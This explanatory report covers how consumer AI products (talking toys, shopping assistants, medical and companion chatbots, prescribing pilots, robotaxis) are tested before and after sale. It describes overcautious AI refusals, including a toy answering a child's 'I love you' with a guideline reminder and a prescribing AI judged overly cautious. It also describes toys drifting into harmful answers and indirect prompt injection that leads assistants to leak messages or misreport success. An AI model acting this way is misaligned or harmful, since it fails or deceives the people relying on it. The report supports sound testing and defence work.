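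Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, complained in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) that nobody had tested the toys on children in a realistic way. His own organisation's researchers also posed as children. Adults can safely ask about knives and self-harm when children should not, but only trials with children, which a later section covers, can show what children ask.

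### Why long conversations are harder

In an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In October 2025 it reported that its newer models had stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations it had picked as likely to cause failures. OpenAI wrote that test and defined reliability itself, so the figure cannot be applied to a toy.

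A language model bases each answer on the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, the toy maker's instructions become a smaller share of the text, and the model's earlier answers act as examples for later ones. An answer that goes slightly too far can therefore lead to one that goes further. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of these steps.

Miko 3 largely avoided this kind of drift in 2025 because it kept almost nothing between prompts. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what the colour was, he got no answer. This design removes most of the hazard, but it also makes Miko 3 a duller companion.

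Testers can measure the weakening by recording the turn at which each conversation fails. Suppose a toy has a 0.1% chance of a first bad answer at each of the first 20 turns and a 1% chance at each turn after that. A test that stops at turn 20 will find failures in about 2% of conversations. Over 60 turns the share is

1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 34%

Testers should base the length of test sessions on how long children actually play, and include some of the longest sessions. If the maker cannot keep long sessions safe, it can end them after a set number of turns, and testers can check that the limit works.

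Makers have little excuse for ending tests early. *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, a commentary on Kumma by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, calls drift into harmful content a known characteristic of such systems. A later section covers what counts as foreseeable in law.

### Designing a misuse test

The test plan starts by describing the people who might misuse the product. For a toy, these might include a four-year-old who repeats a rude word because it gets a reaction, an eight-year-old who likes climbing, a lonely child who won't say goodnight, and a teenage brother who wants the toy to swear. The plan also specifies how patient and skilled each person is. The four-year-old may ask the same thing twenty times but will not invent a cover story, while the brother might spend an hour on one.

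Testers also need to choose hazards by how much harm they do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of how people carry out such tests, concludes that the tests tend to cover what is easy to measure, what regulators ask about and what has caused public controversy. Sex and knives fit that description, but falls injure far more children. Common Sense Media's test included falls only because a tester thought of the bunk bed.

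A written policy can help testers choose test requests more systematically. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) translates a safety policy into formal logic and has a program search for requests that would violate each part of it, so the tester can state which rules the tests covered. However, the tests will miss any hazard the policy omits, such as jumping off furniture, and the method so far handles only single exchanges.

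In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) built a test from questions that parents and teachers had described online. It has 500 questions in ten categories for ages 7 to 11, each written with and without hints that a child is speaking. In a third condition, the model is also told that the user is a child aged 7 to 11. Another AI model scores every answer from 1 to 5.

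Without hints, the 13 models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Hints in the question raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67 over the version without hints. So a single line of instructions can change how suitable a model is for children, which is one more reason to test the finished toy. The result also matters for general chatbots, because a child who borrows a parent's phone may give no sign of being a child.

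Arif and colleagues also wrote 100 scenarios for longer conversations, in which an AI model plays a child with a goal, such as finding out what an unfamiliar phrase means. Answer quality fell by up to 0.96 points during these conversations. Their tests use typed text, but toys take spoken input. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and began talking about the game, even with the age set to 5. Testers should therefore test a toy through its microphone, using recordings of young children's voices and adding background noise.

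The tester must next choose how many times to try each scenario. The report should give both how often a single attempt succeeds and how many scenarios fail at least once over many attempts, because the second figure can differ widely between toys with the same average. For example, two toys might each fail on 2% of attempts across 50 test questions. One fails 2% of the time on every question. The other always fails on one question and never on the rest, so its maker knows exactly what to repair. A child who picks one of the questions at random and asks it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting a bad answer from the first toy and a 2% chance from the second.

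After a repair, the tester should repeat the same scenarios and add new ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute currently relies on human experts who try realistic, adversarial and long conversations, and it plans to turn this work into repeatable automated tests. If PIRG's tests were repeatable in this way, anyone could measure how much difference Alilo's fix had made. Human testers would still have to look for failures that the automated tests don't cover.

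### Counting needless refusals

A toy that answered every question with "ask a grown-up" would pass every test described so far, but it would be useless and sometimes harmful. A frightened child whose toy changes the subject may not ask for help again. When Common Sense Media's testers mentioned being hurt or scared, some toys suggested talking to a trusted adult, some treated the remark as a game and some refused to engage.

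Arif and colleagues found the same fault in language models. In the version without hints, about 25% of answers were refusals that offered no guidance, compared with 84% for questions about self-harm. Even advice to find an adult can be wrong. Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm, about a quarter recommended a parent or relative without qualification, and only 31% clearly recommended someone outside the situation.

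Testers can check for needless refusals by pairing each dangerous question with a harmless one that uses similar words. "How do I light a match?" goes with "Why does a match burn?", and "Where are the pills?" goes with "Why does Grandma take pills?" The toy should decline to explain how to light a match, answer the science question simply, and respond with care if the child says something is wrong. The report should give the rates of both dangerous answers and needless refusals, because a maker can improve either one by making the other worse.

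The acceptable number of refusals depends on the product, and the pass mark should be much stricter for a health chatbot than for a toy. If Curio's rocket changes the subject during a harmless talk about Vikings, a child loses a little fun. A health chatbot that refuses to discuss an overdose may leave someone without urgent advice.

The choice of marker affects both rates. Arif and colleagues used an AI marker that gave lower scores on average than the six others they tried, and they note that a stricter marker is not necessarily more accurate. Before trusting any automatic marker, testers should compare its ratings with those of child psychologists on a sample that includes both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

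### Hidden instructions aimed at assistants

Attackers can manipulate an assistant that reads email or shops online by planting instructions in an email or web page, even if the user does nothing wrong. The assistant's model receives both the user's request and the planted instructions as text. It has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may follow the instructions as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. It could make an assistant forward private messages, buy the wrong product or pay a stranger, and the user may never see the text that caused it.

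A laboratory can test for this with imitation shops and inboxes that contain planted instructions. Testers give the assistant an ordinary task, such as finding a cheap kettle, and record what it does. The assistant's written reply is poor evidence of what it did, since an assistant could report success after sending data to the wrong person.

When Anthropic began a trial of its browser assistant in August 2025, it reported that planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of tests without special defences and 11.2% with them. The November 2025 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, reported results for repeated attempts with a set of strong attacks. About 5% succeeded with one attempt, about a third with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Both results are about a year old, so they do not show how well current assistants resist such attacks.

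The rise with repeated attempts still matters for test design, because reporting only single attempts would have badly understated the risk. Extrapolating from single attempts would have overstated it. If every attempt had had an independent 5% chance of success, about 40% of attacks would have succeeded within ten tries and over 99% within a hundred. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that some situations were much harder to exploit than others.

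Attackers can also reach many people with little effort. If a hidden instruction works on 1% of assistants and a fraudster emails it to a million of them, about 10,000 will follow it. Once developers block that wording, attackers will try others, so a fixed set of planted instructions mainly tests protection against old attacks. The laboratory should also employ skilled testers who know the defences and have time to adapt their attacks to them.

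Nobody has shown how to block every hidden instruction, so the engineers' order of remedies is useful here. A maker can remove much of the hazard by giving the assistant a prepaid card with $50 on it, which caps the loss however often attacks succeed. It can guard against the rest by requiring the user to approve any new payee or message to a stranger. Approval works only if people read what they approve, and someone who confirms twenty purchases a week may stop reading.

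These assistants need their own test for needless refusals. Many instructions on a web page are legitimate, such as a request to enter a postcode or choose a delivery date, and an assistant that ignored them all could not complete an order. Testers should run every task once with the planted instruction and once without it, and count how often the assistant finishes the task and how often it obeys the attacker.

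## Trials with real users and staged release

In nearly all the tests described so far, a researcher or a program played the customer. Real customers forget to mention symptoms, misread answers and keep using a product for months. A trial with people can show how much this matters, and for medical advice it has mattered a great deal.

### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others, who did not know those answers, had listed the relevant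 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each got a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. All four groups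 tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The result for conditions is firmer than the result for level of care, because a trial of this size can miss a small benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly

n = 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses. Detecting an improvement from 44% to 54% takes about 400 per group, and detecting one from 44% to 49% takes about 1,600. With 600 per group, Bean and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit of five points.

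### Where the information was lost

The models suggested a relevant condition less often in conversation than they had alone, partly because participants left out facts the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

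| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation with users. The differences in the last column are within the margin of error, so the new ranking may be due to chance. But a company that chose Llama 3 for its near-perfect score would have given its users no benefit that the trial could detect.

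Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion when they got one. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants' final answers included one only about half as often. A typical conversation included 2.21 possible conditions, 34% of them correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

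The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may exaggerate the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse.

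### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues checked two ways makers might find such problems without recruiting anyone. The first was to test the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same topic. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

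*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which discusses this trial, attributes the difference to the examiner, who assembles the facts before the model is given the case. It argues that the models had enough knowledge to ask for missing facts but were not trained with that objective. This explains the missing symptoms well but explains less about the second half of the problem, since a model that asks all the right questions can still present the correct diagnosis alongside two wrong ones.

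The other approach was to have a language model play the patient. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, doing better than real people on both measures. Their results also varied far less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

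The simulations did not even reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. For GPT-4o, the slope relating real to simulated scores on level of care was 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored about 10 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or slightly negative. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model (the margin on the 0.33 is ±0.25), and a better simulation might match real people more closely. Still, a maker who wants to replace people with simulations should have to show that the two give similar results.

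The problem also arises outside medicine. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated an experiment using real people in place of GPT-4o, which had played users with preferences about writing style. The results differed greatly. Real people often settled for text that was good enough.

### Trials with newer models

The Bean trial used three models from 2024 and collected data between August and October of that year. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at getting details from users. Bean and colleagues left open whether users would benefit from such gains, or whether the gains would only widen the gap between a model's knowledge and the help people get from it.

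The most detailed trial of a newer system is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), from Google and a Boston hospital. In it, 100 real patients chatted with AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE is designed to prevent the first kind of loss by tracking which information is still missing, asking about it, and giving the patient a summary to correct before it offers possible diagnoses. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three did so in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated AMIE's about as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

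A physician watched all 100 chats by screen sharing and never had to stop one. By the zero-failure formula, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a favourable group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the trial excluded mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English and anyone using a phone instead of a computer. All the patients then saw a doctor, so the trial could not show whether they would have chosen the right care on their own, as participants in the Bean trial had to do.

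Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a larger randomized study, in which 13,917 people talked to one of five experimental agents about their symptoms. The study can show which way of interviewing works best, but it had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether using AI leaves people better off. A Chinese trial more closely resembles Bean's. According to its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and compared AI help with ordinary web search. It finished in July 2025, so it too predates the current models. Google has also announced a nationwide randomized study with the American healthcare provider Included Health, in real online appointments.

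A cheaper step is to test for the behaviour that was lacking in the Bean trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes measuring whether a model asks key questions before it advises and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. The paper tests stand-ins for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with and without a short instruction on how to handle a new patient. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to do well with the public, but passing does not ensure that users will find the right advice in a long reply.

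### Effects that build up over weeks

A medical question may take ten minutes, but people talk to companion and therapy chatbots for months. One conversation will not show whether these chatbots help or harm a user's mood or friendships.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited for access. On average, depression symptoms fell by 51% among depressed users and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among anxious users. These improvements were clearly larger than in the waiting group, and the difference remained at eight weeks.

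This is good evidence that the package as a whole helped. A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people who get something new and expect it to work often report feeling better. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer, such as medical advice. The trial therefore doesn't show how well Therabot would work if a company sold it without that supervision.

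Chatbots also need trials with healthy users, because many of them use general chatbots for company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Voice at first seemed to limit loneliness and dependence better than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

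That last finding is the best known and the hardest to interpret. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than four weeks without it.

A later British study came closer to isolating a cause. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal calculations to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned 3,532 people to different versions. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, but grew more attached to them and wanted AI companionship more. A month of use brought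 no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. A satisfaction survey in the first week would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions and missed these later effects. A maker could act on this finding before sale because it controls how strongly its product seeks a relationship with the user.

Four weeks is still short, and trials of this size can easily miss rare disasters. If a companion chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000 each month, a month-long trial with 981 users would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such person. The researchers would then have to work out whether the chatbot caused the harm.

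### Fourteen children and a talking toy

Adults posing as children found the talking toys' worst answers, but a small observation of actual children found a different fault, which was that one toy responded badly to their feelings. For the University of Cambridge report *AI in the Early Years* (2026), Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson watched 14 young children play with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside made by Curio. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it replied with a reminder to keep to its guidelines. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested continuing the fun. It also responded badly to pretend play.

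Like the needless refusals described earlier, these answers can discourage a child from asking for help. Yet none of them would count as dangerous in a test about knives and matches, and the reminder about guidelines may have come from a guardrail working as designed.

A trial this small can find common problems. If a fault affects one child in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 14 children will encounter it. The trial cannot show that a fault is rare, because one that affects 19% of children could still, by chance, affect none of the 14. A play session also cannot show whether a child who owns the toy for a year will come to prefer it to other children. That would take a trial in children's homes, with a comparison group given an ordinary toy.

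### Utah's acne pilot

A *staged release* gives a product to a few users under close supervision and adds more users only if the results meet conditions set in advance. It is the closest consumer AI has come to the way drug companies test medicines. Utah is now trying it with an app that prescribes acne treatment.

The start-up Nolla Health makes the app, Nolla Derm. An adult answers a questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI can then issue a first prescription without a doctor's visit. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the app treats mild to moderate acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. The one-year pilot began on October 5, 2026, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes its three stages. The last column, added here, applies the zero-failure formula to each stage.

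| Stage | What physicians do | Error rate that a clean record could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | About 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on the size of the sample |

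Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot start before late December.

An error rate of 3% would mean 3,000 wrong prescriptions for every 100,000 patients. That is probably tolerable for acne cream, because most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing. The same 100 cases would be far too few for blood thinners. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those could support a much lower limit on the error rate if they were independent and free of errors, but they may not show what happens when people photograph themselves in bad light and forget to mention an allergy.

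An AI could meet the agreement target by chance. If physicians would disagree with 10% of its prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. Physicians who see the AI's choice before forming their own may also agree too readily, so a blind comparison, in which the physician prescribes first, would be more convincing.

After the second stage, the pilot becomes much less likely to catch dangerous prescriptions. If Nolla treats 2,000 patients a month and one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, the monthly sample of 200 would have an 18% chance of including a dangerous one. Over six months, the chance would rise to 70%. Until then, the state depends largely on patients to report side effects.

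### The earlier refill pilot

Utah began a similar pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time. Finding no errors in 250 patients would still be consistent with an overall error rate of 1.2%. The review would also average little more than one patient per drug, so physicians could learn almost nothing from it about most of the drugs.

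Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, a rate that would have missed Nolla's target. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and counting approval by either physician raised the rate to 97%. But no second review is reported for renewals that the first physician approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

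The physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but it would change the product during its trial. The count towards the next stage should therefore start again, at least for the kinds of case affected.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, some weaknesses under deliberate attack and no robust evidence of benefit yet. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the state signed it, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory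 Mitigation* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and KSL reports that board members helped design the acne pilot.

The board was right to complain about the timing, because people who can object only after launch cannot influence the conditions for stopping. Suspension is harder to justify, since physicians were still authorizing every renewal. Neither pilot, as described, has a comparison group, so even a perfect safety record would not show that patients do better than with an ordinary appointment.

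### Cost, delay and consent

Companies' common objection that trials are slow and expensive is truer of some kinds of trial than others. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 conversations in less than eight weeks and paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Doctors' time and staff would add to that, but a maker of a health chatbot could afford it many times over. Brodeur and colleagues needed about eight months to reach 100 patients. Recruitment was so slow that they raised the payment from $25 to $50, and a qualified physician had to sit through every chat.

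Delay matters more for AI than for drugs because AI products change faster. Bean and colleagues published their results almost 16 months after they stopped collecting data, and by then newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Most of that delay came from steps other than the trial itself. A company could run the same trial on a release candidate in two months and publish the results at launch.

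Delaying a good chatbot by six months also harms the people it could have helped in that time. Those who can't get an appointment may have nothing better than a search engine. The case for releasing sooner is strongest when there is already some evidence that the product helps. In the Bean trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one, so withholding those chatbots would have done users little harm.

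Some trials would be wrong to run, such as leaving suicidal people alone with an unproven chatbot or letting a toy tell a four-year-old where the knives are. Researchers can start with invented scenarios, as Bean and colleagues did, then move to real users with a professional watching, and gradually withdraw the professional as evidence accumulates. Each step brings the test closer to real use and increases the risk to participants, who should know that they are in a trial. Nolla's patients give informed consent, though they also pay $4.99 a month, whereas Brodeur and colleagues paid their patients. A company that releases an untested health chatbot to everyone is also running an experiment, but without asking for consent or tracking the outcomes.

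### Which products need a trial

A trial is worth running when the harm would be serious and depends on what people do with the product. A health chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care meets both conditions. Before launch, its maker should run a randomized trial in which members of the public work through invented cases, with one group using a search engine for comparison. If the product will also prescribe or decide on treatment, it needs a supervised trial with real patients and then a staged release, with patient numbers based on how dangerous the treatment is.

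For AI companions and therapy chatbots, a month-long trial is a reasonable minimum before sale. The trial should compare the product with going without it, or with an older version, and should measure dependence and time spent with other people as well as enjoyment. Instead of delaying the sale by a year, the maker can keep following the same participants after launch, and then rely on the wider monitoring of released products.

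A toy that holds open-ended conversations with small children should at least go through supervised play sessions, which even a small company can afford. Makers who advertise a toy as a friend should also test it in homes for several weeks. A toy that only reads out fixed stories needs no more testing than an ordinary toy.

A passenger in a self-driving car has little influence on whether it brakes in time, so its maker will learn more from releasing it in stages, by area and weather, than from a trial of passengers' behaviour. Cars that hand control back to a human driver are an exception, because only a trial with drivers can measure how quickly they respond after an hour of doing nothing. For a shopping assistant with a $50 spending limit, a small early release is probably enough, provided the maker checks whether people read the details of the purchases they approve.

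Repeating a full trial after every software update would be excessive. Scripted tests can cover most updates, but a new trial is needed when the maker changes how the product asks questions, presents its advice or encourages people to keep talking. A new trial is also needed for a new group of users. Fadul hopes to offer Nolla's app to patients from the age of 13, and trials with adults can't show how teenagers will answer its questionnaire, however many adult cases are free of problems.

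## What is learned after sale from incidents, monitoring and recalls

Once a product is on general sale, it soon gets more use than any trial could give it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's investigation notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, a fault that occurs on average once in a million miles has an 86% chance of appearing within a week. Someone still has to notice it, and the first people to encounter it are customers and bystanders who did not agree to take part in a test.

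### From a report to a recall

Post-market surveillance starts with reports of harm, which can come from customers, doctors, police, journalists or the product's own logs. The maker also needs a *denominator*, the amount of use that produced those reports, such as miles driven or conversations held. Dividing reports by use gives a rate that the maker can compare with the one it expected.

A *signal* is a rise in reports that chance would seldom produce. Suppose a health chatbot normally gets four reports of dangerous advice a month, and this month it gets nine with no change in use. If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce nine or more in about 2% of months. That justifies a closer look, but a company that checks every month has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

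Investigators next look for the cause by reading the logs, trying to reproduce the failure and checking what changed just before it began. The maker can often limit the damage before it has a fix. In 2026, Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. It first tightened the weather limits on where they could go, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to keep the cars out of closed construction zones.

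The maker also has to tell users about the fault, because some may already have acted on the product's faulty output. If a chatbot told someone with chest pain to wait, correcting next week's version won't help them. The last step is a recall, which for a kettle means getting the product back or refunding the buyer, but for software often means an update over the internet.

### Why a count of reports says little

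Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three things together. Written as a formula:

reports = amount of use × harm rate × share of harms reported

Two invented chatbots show how misleading the count can be.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 100 | 20 |
| Conversations | 50 million | 20 million |
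| Reports per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Share of harms reported | 50% | 5% |
| Harms per million conversations | 4 | 20 |

B does five times as much harm per conversation as A, but A has five times as many reports. After adjusting for use, A still has twice as many because its maker keeps better logs. Ranking products by their reports therefore favours companies that don't look for problems.

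The same thing happens with cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for a customer to call.

### What American crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A company must report a self-driving car's crash within five days of learning of it if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, an airbag went off, or a vehicle was towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

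Companies used to have one day to report some of the worst crashes to NHTSA, but the deadline is now longer. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days. It adds that most companies call the agency straight away after a notable crash. According to NHTSA, Waymo called on January 23, 2026, the day one of its cars struck a child near a school, and filed the required report five days later. Under the longer deadline, the agency learned of the crash that day only because Waymo chose to call.

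A bigger weakness is that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data is missing, so it can include every company that files reports. If junctions account for a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the company's cars are not necessarily safer at junctions, because they may crash more often everywhere.

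### Waymo and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
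| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58.

These figures depend on how Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers. It counts their crashes only in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

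Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* objects that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research behind its safety claims. The best answer is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, though the researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage data.

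They also had to filter out minor crashes. Of 736 reported crashes involving several companies' cars, they judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, so comparing the raw count with police records would have overstated the cars' crash rate more than fourfold. Counting only those more serious crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall, but only 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

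Critics also dispute which drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone, so beating it is easier than matching the competent, careful driver described in the new UN rules. But nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues for comparing robotaxis with the taxi and Uber drivers they would replace. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet. It also notes discrepancies in the city's data. City Journal disputes the finding and says that robotaxis meet even the standard set by professional drivers.

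Professional drivers are a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to license robotaxis, but this result is weak. It compares Waymo's crashes around the country with crashes in one city, which has its own roads and speeds. There are also very few serious crashes. If three crashes meet Waymo's definition, the expected number over the same distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 9, and counting one or two more could change the ranking.

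Deaths are rarer still. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take about a billion miles to know how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Most of the evidence also comes from city streets, because Waymo's cars did little freeway driving before November 2025. The human figures leave out freeways too, so the comparison is fair but doesn't measure freeway safety.

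Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. No test before sale could have shown this so directly. However, the record took years of public driving to collect, and it applies to only one company.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it.

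Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had long designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved on to clear the road. A simple track test with a stopped bus could have missed this, because the software also had to treat the car as blocking something.

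| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring records an event later identified as the first known case |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| October 30 | A company safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| November 17 | Every affected car has the fix |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

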